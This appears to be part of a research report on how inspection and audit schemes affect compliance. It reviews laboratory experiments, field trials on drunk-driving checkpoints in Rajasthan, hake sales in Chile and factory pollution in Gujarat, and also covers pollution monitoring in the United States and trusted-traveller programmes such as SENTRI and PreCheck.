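Random auditing produced the highest compliance. Friesen's scheme needed the fewest inspections, as the theory predicted, and Harrington's came between them. A regulator would therefore have to choose between the highest compliance and the fewest inspections. Cason and Gangadharan note that Harrington's scheme did well on compliance per inspection.

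In Clark, Friesen and Muller's test of Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time in the light group and 75% in the heavy group. The instructions called the choices "Option A" and "Option B". Cason and Gangadharan used the words "comply" and "violate" in a similar test and found compliance rates of 11% and 63%, so the moral language doesn't appear to have made people more honest.

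In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, 114 Purdue University undergraduates made an average of 61 decisions each across seven versions of the game. The inspection rates and fines came from the worked example of Harrington's model, while the cost of complying and the chance of returning to the light group varied. The table shows how often participants in the heavy group broke the rules.

| Chance of returning to the light group after passing an inspection | Cost of complying | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
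|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 200 | 100% | 49% |
| 10% | 375 | 100% | 81% |
| 90% | 7 | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 100 | 0% | 18% |
| 90% | 200 | 0% | 37% |
| 90% | 375 | 100% | 64% |

Violations rose with the cost of complying and fell when participants had a better chance of returning to lighter checks, but much more gradually than the model predicts. The clearest test of the reward is at a cost of 200, where the model predicts that raising the chance of return from 10% to 90% would cut violations from 100% to zero. In the experiment, they fell from 49% to 37%.

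Where the model predicted that participants in the light group would always break the rules, they did so between 73% and 93% of the time. Violations there became more common with experience. At a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, the light group's violation rate was 89% over the whole experiment and 96% in the last three of the seven games. The heavy group's rate had fallen to 29% in those last games.

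With the same cost and chance of return, the model predicts that about 31% of all decisions will be compliant, and participants complied in 30%. The figures are close because two errors nearly cancel out. Some participants in the light group complied when the model predicted they wouldn't, and more than a third of decisions in the heavy group were violations when the model predicted none.

The prospect of returning to lighter checks also achieved less than Harrington's model suggests. When participants had only a 10% chance of return, they complied in about 42% of decisions, because they spent much longer in the heavy group. Given the game's inspection probabilities, this required about 43 inspections per 100 decisions, compared with 31 when the chance was 90%. Both versions therefore produced about one compliant decision per inspection. With this group of students, a stricter regulator would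 have obtained more compliance but carried out more inspections, much like the trade-off that Clark and colleagues found between schemes.

### People who only roughly follow their incentives

Cason and Gangadharan explain the gradual changes with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. If option *i* is worth *U*ᵢ, the chance that someone chooses it is

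exp(*U*ᵢ/*μ*) / Σ exp(*U*ⱼ/*μ*),

where *μ* measures how imprecise people's choices are. With two options of equal value, people choose each half the time. If one is better by an amount equal to *μ*, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three times *μ*, 95% of the time. The researchers also tested whether fear of risk could explain the results, and found no sign of it.

This affects every threshold in the earlier calculations. An inspector who sets the detection probability just above *v*/(*v* + *F*) makes honesty only slightly more profitable than cheating. People who calculated perfectly would all be honest, but under this model close to half of real people would cheat. The lottery that visited 31 firms just over two thirds of the time would keep about 16 of them compliant instead of all 31. Harrington's best parameters have the same weakness, since they leave firms in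 the heavy group almost indifferent between complying and cheating. Inspectors need a margin above the threshold, which makes it more expensive to deter everyone.

The case against uniform checking is also weaker when people choose imprecisely. In the earlier comparison, an equal rate of 29 visits per 100 firms deterred nobody, but some people who respond gradually to inspection rates would comply even at that level.

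Tax experiments suggest that light checks can also be made more effective by auditing a person's past returns after finding a violation. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 study by Alm and colleagues that compared a purely random 5% audit rate with rules under which a discovered violation led to further audits. Compliance was higher when the further audits covered past years than when they covered future ones. People facing future audits could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two years, but they could not undo false returns they had already filed if the audits covered past years.

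Suppose a tax office audits 5% of people at random each year and, whenever it finds cheating, also audits that person's two previous years. Someone who cheats every year then has about a 14% chance of being caught for any one false return, without the office auditing more people at random. This could suit a trusted tier whose members leave lasting records, such as accounts or payment logs. It doesn't work for something like a factory's emissions if nobody can measure them afterwards.

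### Small stakes and assigned roles

The laboratory evidence is best at showing how people reason about checks. In Bowlin's experiment, the auditors neglected strategic risk, and the experimenter could see exactly what they knew and what the managers did in response. The laboratory evidence is much weaker at showing how often real wrongdoers adapt. Bowlin gave some participants the role of manager and the power to falsify accounts, so how often they did so can't be used as *m*, the share of adaptive wrongdoers in the earlier break-even calculation. Cason and Gangadharan's students also don't resemble a normal population, because every one of them broke the rules at least a third of the time, and many real employees would never do so.

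The stakes are also tiny. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, 1,500 units were worth one American dollar, so complying at a cost of 200 units meant giving up about 13 cents, and the largest fine was 20 cents. People might follow their incentives more closely if the amounts were larger. Experimenters can't impose serious losses either. About one in seven of Bhaskar's participants finished the game with negative earnings, and Bhaskar paid them nothing for playing. Experiments like these can't show how someone behaves when a single betrayal would bring a fortune or a prison sentence.

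Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that some professionals try hard to learn in advance what will be checked. Bhaskar cites a survey by Houston and Stefaniak in which most American audit partners said they try to predict which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect. At one of the four largest accounting firms, partners and practice leaders illicitly obtained the PCAOB's confidential plans for upcoming inspections, which led to criminal prosecutions. Players in the games above had no way to obtain the inspector's plan illicitly.

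## Field trials of random, rotating and targeted inspection

Drivers, market traders and factory owners have more to lose than the students in the compliance experiments, and more ways to escape notice. In each of three field trials, economists worked with a government agency and chose at random where its inspectors would go. Results from Rajasthan and Chile support checks that are spread out or hard to predict, while those from Gujarat support letting inspectors go where they expect trouble.

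### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Before 2010, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of evening checkpoints involving 223 police stations there in 2010 and 2011. Local police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, officers then used the top-ranked place every time, as far as they could, and always on the same day or days of the week. At 72 stations, they moved among the three places on random days, following a schedule set by the researchers. The other 76 stations ran no checkpoint campaign. The checkpoints ran one to three times a week for one to three months.

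The researchers counted accidents and deaths across each station's whole area, so the counts included those involving drivers who had switched to another local road. Averaged over all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes both reductions to rotation, but its results tables show that these figures combine both kinds of checkpoint and that rotation alone produced larger reductions.

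| Checkpoints | Change in night accidents | 95% confidence interval | Change in night deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating among three places | −35% | −58% to −13% | −36% | −75% to +4% |
| Fixed at the best place | −8% | −31% to +15% | −22% | −55% to +11% |

These figures are for stations whose own officers ran the checkpoints. Special teams from district headquarters ran them elsewhere, with no clear difference in accidents.

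The trial is good evidence that rotating checkpoints prevented more accidents than fixed ones (*p* = 0.013), but the difference in deaths could easily be chance (*p* = 0.49). The trial doesn't show that fixed checkpoints were useless, since their effect on deaths could be anything from a large fall to a small rise. Rotation prevented only about one night accident per station every three months.

Some of that gain may have come from drivers travelling earlier. Daytime accidents rose slightly at the rotating stations, cancelling nearly half of the fall at night, but the rise is well within the range of chance.

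The fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers as the campaign went on, but night accidents around them had not clearly fallen. A falling catch looks like success, as in the earlier example with 1,000 parties, so police who judged the fixed checkpoints by their catch could easily have misread them. Surveyors at the roadside found that the average checkpoint caught 1.26 drunk car drivers and motorcyclists. This number fell by about 0.1 for each week of the campaign at the fixed places and hardly changed at the rotating places.

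### How drivers learned which roads were safe

Banerjee and colleagues explain the results with a model of a driver who chooses each night between three roads and staying sober at home. The driver weighs the pleasure of the trip against

π × λ × *c*,

where π is how likely the driver thinks it is that a crackdown is under way, λ is the chance of meeting a checkpoint on that road if so, and *c* is the cost of meeting one. Economists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who can learn what each slot machine pays only by playing it. A driver who stays at home, or keeps to one road, learns nothing about checks on the others.

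The researchers looked for the drivers' starting beliefs that best reproduced the accidents and arrests in the trial. During a crackdown, drivers seem to have expected a checkpoint on the main road on about 14% of nights, on the second road on 12% and on the third on 6%. They also thought a crackdown had about a one in five chance of ending each night, which fits the short campaigns the police had run against other traffic offences.

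Drivers held some of these beliefs much more firmly than others. If a driver starts with a belief *b* that is worth *n* nights of experience, the belief later becomes

(*nb* + checkpoints met) / (*n* + trips).

For the second road, *n* is about 8, so one trip without meeting the police lowers the expected chance only from 12% to 11%. For the third road, *n* is close to zero, so after one such trip the driver is convinced that nobody checks there.

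This explains an odd result from the end of the trial. The researchers planned a final checkpoint on the second road, including at stations without a campaign, and 109 stations held it. Police at the fixed stations, which had not checked that road before, caught about a third fewer drunk drivers than police at stations without a campaign, although the difference could be due to chance. Drivers who had met the police on the main road apparently suspected the second road too. In the model, they went to the third road instead. Rotation removed that option, and police at the rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers at the final checkpoint than those at stations without a campaign.

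The model also gives the best way to use 20 checkpoints over 120 days, depending on what drivers believe at the start.

| Drivers' starting beliefs | Police announce the campaign | Best length | Share of checks on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
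| Correct | Yes | More than 22 days | Anything from 5% to 95% | 100% |

Given what drivers actually believed, the police need a long campaign on all three roads to convince them that the checks are real and could happen on any road. Drivers with correct beliefs would already know how long a crackdown lasts and how the police divide their checks. They would only need to find out that one had begun, and the police could alert the most drivers soonest with a checkpoint on the busiest road. The case for spreading checks out therefore depends partly on how little people know about them.

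Even in the third row, the police keep two of the 20 checks for the other roads. If they put all 20 on the main road, well-informed drivers would know that the others were unchecked and switch at once. The two checks provide a minimum level of random checking, which can be this low because the model's drivers dread a checkpoint so much. The estimate of that dread, *c*, has a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. The trial also had no group of well-informed drivers, so the 97% is an extrapolation. The researchers did observe the 35% fall in accidents under rotation.

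### Fish vendors in Chile

Each September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish, while it breeds. Most people buy hake at open-air markets, where groups of vendors move together from one neighbourhood to another on set days of the week. If a vendor sells hake during the ban, the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, can confiscate the fish and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial during the 2015 ban with all 106 groups of vendors in five regions outside the capital.

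Inspectors visited 83 of the groups, 39 on a regular weekly timetable and 44 on days that changed from week to week. The researchers separately assigned 49 groups to one visit a week and 34 to two. They also randomised a public information campaign, which reached about half of the inspected groups.

Inspectors couldn't measure how much hake was on sale from their own records, because vendors had a strong reason to hide it from them. The researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers instead, mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display. The results come from about 900 visits to stalls, and the outcome is whether the shopper could have bought hake in any form.

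| Inspection visits | Effect on the chance of finding hake for sale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable days | −19 points | −38 to −1 |
| Regular timetable | −6 points | −22 to +10 |
| Once a week | −16 points | −34 to +1 |
| Twice a week | −7 points | −26 to +12 |

Sales also fell by 36 percentage points in the markets that had neither inspections nor the information campaign, and the effects in the table are in addition to that fall. The difference between unpredictable and regular visits is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). The researchers kept the number of visits per week the same, so the difference is due to the timetable alone.

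Vendors adapted to the timetable by selling where inspectors didn't go. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake at a market inspectors had not visited than at one they had. Vendors inspected on varying days and at different markets cut their sales by 9 points more than those always inspected at the same market on the same weekday. This evidence is weaker than the comparison in the table because Sernapesca chose which of a group's markets to visit.

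Vendors also found ways to sell hake under inspection. Some kept it in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen stock from August, before the ban, and inspectors seldom fined them. Many of these vendors told the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or "freezing" it. Shoppers found neither practice in markets far from inspections. Vendors had thus lowered both parts of the detection probability.

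### Can inspectors visit too often?

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that more frequent visits backfired because they taught vendors the inspectors' weaknesses sooner. The numbers in their simulation show how that could happen. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to a vendor and a fine costs 18. A vendor who sells openly stops when the chance of a visit exceeds 1/18, or about 6%. If hiding the fish costs 0.1 and avoids 70% of fines, the vendor stops only when the chance of a visit exceeds

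(1 − 0.1) / (18 × 0.3),

which is about 17%. A vendor who has learned to hide fish therefore needs three times as many visits to deter them. Each visit raises the vendor's estimate of how often inspectors come, but it also gives the vendor another chance to see where they look.

The evidence that this happened is suggestive at best. One visit a week did better than two by 9 points, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). The week-by-week figures fit the explanation, since the two groups started out alike and the more frequently visited vendors sold more by the end, but the researchers hadn't registered their tests of learning in advance. Their model also predicts that the ranking will eventually reverse, because once vendors have learned all they can, extra visits only make selling riskier. The ban lasted only a month, so the trial couldn't test this prediction.

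The problem with frequent visits seems to have been a loophole that inspectors could have closed. If they had also fined vendors for selling "frozen" hake, vendors would have learned much less of use from another visit. An agency in this position should find out what people learn from each check before it reduces the number of checks.

Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca about 10% more than regular ones because it had to keep staff available on more days. But Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that unpredictable visits cost $4.51 per fish saved, compared with $13.11 for regular visits and $4.98 for the information campaign. The government chose to expand the campaign, which asked consumers not to buy hake and did not rely on inspections that vendors could evade.

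### Factories in Gujarat

The best evidence for targeting comes from another Indian state, Gujarat, where the pollution control board normally uses its own judgement to decide which factories to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, persuaded the board to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The board had to assign the extra inspections at random.

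The trial covered 960 plants, half of them in the group with extra inspections. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant was in, and that they responded to similar findings in much the same way in both groups. At the end of the trial, the researchers surveyed 791 of the plants and took their own pollution readings. Most of the remaining plants had closed, at similar rates in the two groups.

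Doubling the inspections had little effect. Without the extra inspections, 61% of pollution readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised this by 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +7.8). The share of readings more than five times over the limit, about 7%, barely changed. Any improvement came from plants near the limit rather than from the worst polluters.

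Duflo and colleagues suspected this was because the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants, not because inspections don't work in Gujarat. The extra inspections had turned up fewer extreme violations than the ones the board chose itself. The trial couldn't test this explanation directly, because it compared plants that had extra random inspections with plants that didn't, and no group received the same number of extra inspections at the board's discretion. The researchers therefore built a model of how the board picks plants and how plants respond, and used the trial's results to estimate it.

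They found that the board targeted its inspections very heavily. Half the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to pollute most might receive ten. In simulations, the inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

Targeting has two advantages in this model. Heavy polluters face larger expected penalties if an inspector finds them, so the threat of inspection is more likely to make them run their pollution controls. They also have more pollution to remove. If the controls halve emissions, a plant at six times the limit cuts its pollution by three times the limit, while a plant at 1.2 times the limit cuts it by only 0.6 times the limit. But inspectors who concentrate too much on heavy polluters miss cleaner-looking plants that could reduce their emissions cheaply.

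The threefold advantage is striking because the board's information was poor, although its inspectors apparently had some ways of recognising dirty plants besides its own latest measurements. In the year after the trial, plants where the researchers had measured more than five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants, against an average of 1.39. The researchers had not passed these readings on, and the difference remained when they allowed for the board's latest measurements.

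Further simulations in the supplement suggest that a regulator with poor information should concentrate its inspections rather than spread them evenly. When the board could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, its best plan was to inspect the few plants with the most alarming signs. It did better to spread inspections more widely when it could observe 60%, because it could then trust moderately bad signs as well.

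The threefold figure comes from a model, but the model is based on a large trial with a regulator, and the advantage is big enough to remain even if the estimate is quite inaccurate. If plants found ways to undo half the effect of targeted inspections and none of the effect of random ones, targeting would still cut pollution one and a half times as much as random inspection. Random inspections would do as well only if evasion wiped out two thirds of the effect of targeting.

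### Why targeting did badly on the roads and well at the factories

Part of the answer is that the inspectors' information was more useful in Gujarat than in Rajasthan. Rajasthan's police chiefs could rank the roads, but the roads differed little. In the model, about 26% of potential drunk drivers were drunk on the main road on a given night before the campaign, compared with 25% on the second road and 21% on the third. The main road therefore had 36% of the drunk driving on these roads, only slightly more than an equal share of 33%. Under the break-even rule, concentrating checks there could gain very little even if nobody changed roads. In Gujarat, factories' pollution ranged from within the limit to more than ten times the limit, so even a rough idea of which factories were dirtiest was useful.

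The people being inspected also differed in how easily they could avoid inspection. A driver could easily take another road, and a fish vendor could easily wait for another market day. A factory can't move to a district with fewer inspections, and the surest way for it to look cleaner is to pollute less. It could still run its pollution controls only when it expected a visit, but that is harder when visits are rare and unscheduled.

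Learning was probably slower at the factories too, although the trial didn't measure it. If inspectors visit a plant once a year on average, at random times, it has about a 37% chance of going a year without a visit, so the owner can learn very little from one quiet year. In Chile, a vendor who saw inspectors every Tuesday needed only a few weeks to notice the pattern.

Fast learning isn't always bad for the inspector, however. Drivers at Rajasthan's rotating stations also learned quickly, but they learned that the police might be on any of the three roads, which is the point of a mixed strategy. Fast learning hurt the fixed checkpoints because drivers could switch to other roads.

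### Applying the results to trusted people

None of the trials gave anyone lighter checks for good conduct. The police in Rajasthan varied their checks by place, the inspectors in Chile varied the timing and number of their visits, and the extra inspections in Gujarat went to plants regardless of their record. The results therefore can't show whether the prospect of lighter checks improves behaviour, as Harrington's model predicts.

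The trials show that ordinary people can find and use a gap in the checks. Drivers and vendors did so within weeks, to avoid fines of roughly $50 and $200. Members of a trusted tier, such as holders of a trusted traveller's card, often don't have to search for the gap.

The size of the effects is harder to apply to trusted tiers. Changing roads takes a driver a few minutes, while joining a trusted tier may require a background check or years of service. The trials therefore probably overstate how readily outsiders would move into such a tier. They may be a better guide to people already in it, who can use the lighter checks without moving. Some Chilean vendors, for example, obeyed the hake ban at the markets inspectors visited and broke it at the others.

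Gujarat's system comes closest to trust-tiered scrutiny, since the plants that looked clean were in effect a trusted tier with less than one inspection a year. The trial supports such an arrangement for harms like total pollution, which build up across many parties and which inspectors can partly predict. It does not support it for a single disastrous leak from a plant with a good record, because an average over 960 plants provides almost no evidence about such events. The result also depends on it being hard for a dirty plant to look clean, whereas it is not hard for the enemy in Sobel's model to fake a clean record.

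An agency could test a trusted tier directly by randomly assigning half of the newly qualified members to lighter checks, keeping the others on full checks, and measuring violations in both groups by an independent method, as the mystery shoppers did. This would show whether ordinary violations increase under lighter checks, but it would probably miss the rare member who is planning something serious. If one in every 1,000 members is planning something serious, a trial of 500 members has only about a 40% chance of including any.

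## Records of inspection programmes in ordinary use

Few agencies let economists decide where their inspectors go. Most inspection programmes run for years without such involvement, so to learn how people respond to a gap in the checks, researchers need measurements from when the inspectors are away. In the United States, satellites happen to provide these for air pollution.

### Cleaner air on sampling days

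Under the Clean Air Act, every American county has to keep the particles in its air below national limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks this with ground monitors, most of which collect particles on filters that technicians must handle and analyse. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $41,000 a year if it samples every day and about $21,000 if it samples every sixth day. Many sites therefore sample every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the calendar before the year begins.

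*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compares pollution on sampling days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. It uses data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. In the areas around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

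The gap is hard to explain in any other way. The sampling day moves back one weekday with each cycle, so in 42 days it falls once on every day of the week, and weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Pollution was similar on the five unmonitored days and dipped only on the sampling day. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to track the sampling schedule.

| Monitoring site | Extra pollution on days without scheduled sampling |
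|---|---|
| Samples every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Samples every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Samples every day (same six-day calendar applied) | None detected |
| Mostly samples every sixth day, for pollutants with no legal limit | None detected |
| Sixth-day sites that later closed, while they operated | 2.1% |
| The same sites after they closed | None detected |

The last two rows cover 490 sites that the authorities closed. The national sampling calendar continued after that, so Zou knew on which days those sites would have sampled. After a site closed, pollution rose on its former sampling days and hardly changed on other days, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open. Polluters had apparently been emitting less on sampling days, rather than moving the same pollution to other days.

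The gap makes the official pollution figures slightly too low. If ground-level pollution differs by the same 1.6%, the average over sampling days is about 1.3% below the true average. The gap was close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean, but more than 7% when the previous month's average had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If the gap were 7% all year, a county with a true average of almost 15.9 would record 15.

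Zou's evidence on who was responsible is less direct. The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories, and a factory seldom knows last month's readings. Local governments know them and can issue air quality warnings that ask residents to drive less and use less energy. Such warnings were 10% more likely to start on sampling days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied, so warnings can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by a day.

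Anyone could look up which five days in six the monitors would miss, yet average pollution rose by only 1.6% on those days. To exploit a gap fully, people must know about it, have something to gain and have an easy way to respond. In this case many separate polluters would have had to act together, whereas a single determined wrongdoer does not need to coordinate with anyone.

One remedy is to sample on random days, but Zou points out that technicians need notice to collect the filters. A random list drawn up each January might leak, since the local governments that would receive it seem to be among those responding to the sampling calendar. Sampling every third day cut the gap by more than half without any secrecy, though Zou still found some response at third-day sites far from any daily monitor.

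### Monitors that miss the worst days

State and local agencies run most of these monitors, so they also influence whether a reading exists. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), Mu, Rubin and Zou used local governments' pollution alerts to identify days when those governments expected bad air, and tested whether monitors missed more readings on those days.

A monitor in Jersey City came under suspicion for shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. Tests of more than 1,300 monitors then showed clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

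EPA rules make this possible, because an agency generally needs to deliver only 75% of the scheduled readings in each quarter. A site that samples daily could miss the 22 worst days of a quarter and still qualify. Some missing readings may have innocent causes, since hot, still weather makes smog worse and might also make equipment fail. Readings missing from one monitor on smoggy days therefore prove little. Similar gaps at several monitors in the same area are harder to explain innocently, but they don't prove that anyone switched the monitors off on purpose.

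### Trusted lanes at the border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs four programmes for travellers who have passed a background check and an interview. Global Entry, the largest, is for people arriving by air. SENTRI covers crossings from Mexico, NEXUS mainly covers crossings from Canada, and FAST is for lorry drivers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Trusted Travelers* (2014) that the first inspection at the busiest crossing with SENTRI lanes took 25 seconds on average for a trusted traveller and 68 seconds for anyone else. One officer could therefore inspect 144 trusted vehicles an hour or 53 ordinary ones. By CBP's figures, the programmes saved more than 270,000 officer hours in total in 2013.

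CBP officials said this let officers concentrate on travellers they knew less about. CBP also valued the hours at $15.5 million in avoided costs. The saved hours improve security only if officers spend them on other travellers, as RAND assumed in its model. The number of hours saved doesn't show whether officers used them to catch more smugglers.

Officers can still send trusted travellers they find suspicious for a closer inspection, and a computer sends others at random. In 2013, closer inspections found a violation in about 1 in 140 ordinary travellers and fewer than 1 in 3,000 trusted ones. GAO warned that the two rates are not directly comparable because CBP selects people differently in each group.

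Trusted and ordinary travellers could be equally honest and still have very different violation rates, because officers refer them for different reasons. Suppose that in both groups, inspectors find a violation in 1 of every 70 people referred on suspicion and 1 of every 3,000 referred at random. If half of the referrals of ordinary travellers are based on suspicion and half are random, inspectors find a violation in about 1 in 137 of them. If almost all referrals of trusted travellers are random, their rate is close to 1 in 3,000. Trusted travellers probably do break the rules less often, since CBP has vetted them, but these rates can't show by how much.

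CBP could get a better answer by comparing only random referrals, chosen in the same way in both kinds of lane. Its COMPEX system, which picks ordinary travellers at random for detailed inspection, might have allowed this. Officers at crossings that GAO visited had been using COMPEX in the trusted lanes as well, on top of the separate random checks for trusted travellers, so those travellers faced more random inspections than everyone else. After CBP took COMPEX out of the trusted lanes in 2013, trusted travellers still faced their separate random checks, but CBP no longer had one system of random selection covering both kinds of lane.

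In *A Review of the Secure Electronic Network for Travelers Rapid Inspection Program*, the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) noted problems in how CBP decided the frequency of random compliance inspections and how it documented the results. Even well-chosen random checks are of little use for measurement if officers don't record what they find.

### Smugglers who borrow someone else's trust

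Drug smugglers have used the SENTRI lanes without joining the programme. KPBS's *Smugglers Use SENTRI Drivers To Move Drugs Across San Diego Border* describes how smugglers watched members who kept regular habits and parked for hours in Mexico, then attached magnetic containers of drugs under the members' cars. Accomplices recovered the containers on the American side. Many members were easy to spot because they had never removed the windshield stickers that CBP once issued.

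Immigration officials had counted 29 such cases around San Diego since July 2011, including six in which the driver got past inspectors. Inspectors may have missed more than six in 29, because the authorities hear about a successful delivery only if something goes wrong afterwards, for instance when a driver looks under the car before the smugglers have retrieved the goods. There could have been anywhere from very few to hundreds of other deliveries.

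A gang in El Paso obtained keys to the cars of SENTRI members, according to an FBI complaint described in KUT's *El Paso Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler*. The gang put marijuana in the boot at night in Mexico and collected it in Texas the next morning. One member, a teacher, spent more than a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. CBP officials said they would not change SENTRI as a result.

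Jackson and colleagues had warned of this route into a trusted tier. Better vetting can't close it, but random inspections of the vehicles could help if inspectors looked underneath.

### What the inspector general found in Global Entry

CBP re-checks all its trusted members against law enforcement databases every 24 hours. This largely fixes the problem of outdated background checks that worried Jackson and colleagues, although the databases can't show that a member without a new warrant or other record has decided to break the law.

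The first approval can also be wrong. DHS OIG's *CBP's Global Entry Program Is Vulnerable to Exploitation* (2019) reports that four members in a random sample of those approved in 2016 and 2017 should not have qualified. One had several arrests, and another had a narcotics violation for which the officer had never obtained the court papers. Officers also let some members leave the arrivals area without verifying their automated kiosk receipts, so an impostor might have got through with a fake receipt.

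The public version leaves out the sample size, so outsiders can't work out an error rate. The auditors also sampled only from the 663,936 approved members whose names had produced a possible match in a database. Their result shows how well officers dealt with warning signs. It doesn't cover members with no warning signs, which is the group a careful infiltrator would want to join.

CBP's vetting centre was supposed to run similar checks itself by auditing at least 20 applications a month, but DHS OIG found that it had done fewer than required.

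### PreCheck and the pressure to grow

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs PreCheck, the trusted-traveller programme at American airports. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* explains that TSA once treated passengers as roughly equal risks and relied on better scanners, until queues, budgets and complaints led it towards tiered screening.

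PreCheck members can generally keep on their shoes, belts and light jackets and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. TSA says it uses unpredictable security measures and doesn't guarantee any member the lighter screening, but it doesn't publish how often it selects members for more screening.

By March 2023 the programme had more than 15 million members, and about 29% of travellers went through its lanes, according to GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2024). TSA had approved 99.94% of applications since late 2019. Jackson and colleagues imagined a background check that turned away a fifth of innocent applicants, far more than TSA rejects in practice. The low rejection rate keeps the programme large and popular. People with serious convictions may not apply, so the approval rate doesn't prove that the vetting is lax. But an attacker with no criminal record and no known links to terrorism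 would probably pass.

When more people use a trusted lane, an agency can spend more effort on the public lane, so it has a reason to expand the trusted one. DHS OIG's *Security Enhancements Needed to the PreCheck Initiative* (2015) reports that Congress also pressed TSA to expand, telling it to make a quarter of passengers eligible for faster screening by the end of 2013 and to plan for half by the end of 2014.

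TSA got close to half of passengers into PreCheck screening by adding people who had never applied. Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* that TSA had used four methods to choose passengers for PreCheck. He considered it sound to recruit applicants for individual vetting and to accept people whom other government programmes had already vetted. He thought the other two methods created vulnerabilities. TSA used automatic risk rules to select passengers who had not applied, and it sent some members of the public to the PreCheck lanes at random, a practice called managed inclusion.

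Managed inclusion randomly selected some unvetted people for lighter checks, which is the opposite of what a random floor does. TSA used sniffer dogs and officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour as a partial substitute for vetting.

The automatic rules gave PreCheck screening to a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had served several years in prison. A checkpoint officer recognised the passenger from news coverage and told a supervisor, who said to take no further action. The customs officer who stopped Ahmed Ressam, by contrast, had been free to act on a suspicion. TSA later agreed to clarify that its officers could send a PreCheck passenger to the standard lane.

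Since July 2025 ordinary passengers have generally been able to keep their shoes on too, and Hirasuna (2026), in *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11*, reported that TSA was considering loosening its rules further. In September 2026 TSA introduced "Gateside by TSA PreCheck" at 13 airports, which let PreCheck members go through security without flying. Cooper (2026), in *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago*, reported in October that, according to some of the airports, TSA had already cut the scheme back.

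Scripps News' *TSA scales back program that lets non-travelers access airport gates* (2026) noted that the agency hadn't said why, so the decision isn't evidence of a security problem. A security problem is still plausible, because an attacker using Gateside could test the screening without buying a ticket. The attackers Chakrabarti and Strauss described had to take a flight for each test.

### Worksites excused from routine inspection

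The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, exempts members of its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine planned inspections. To qualify for the top level, a worksite must have injury rates below its industry's average and pass an on-site review, which OSHA repeats every few years. OSHA still inspects members after a death or a formal complaint.

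OSHA has long pointed out that members' rates of serious injury are about half their industries' averages. This is weak evidence about the effect of membership, because sites need a low rate to join. Even if the exemption made every member slightly more careless, members as a group would still look safer than average. Employers also record the injuries themselves, and a site that wants to keep its status has a reason to leave some out. The local agencies that run air monitors have a similar incentive.

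GAO reviewed OSHA's scheme, which exempts member sites from routine inspections, in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It found that OSHA's oversight did not ensure that only qualified sites stayed in, and that OSHA had set no goals or measures for judging whether the scheme worked. Members had better safety records than other employers, but nobody had shown that membership was the reason or that members stayed as safe once routine inspections stopped. OSHA could learn more by comparing members with equally safe sites outside the scheme, using injury figures from hospitals or insurers.

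### Random audits as a measuring instrument

People usually defend a random floor as a deterrent, but it also lets an agency estimate how much wrongdoing occurs in the trusted tier. In the example with 1,000 parties, inspectors who check only the 100 untrusted parties learn nothing about the 900 trusted ones. If they also check 100 of the trusted parties at random and catch two wrongdoers, they can estimate that the tier contains about 18, because each party in the sample represents nine.

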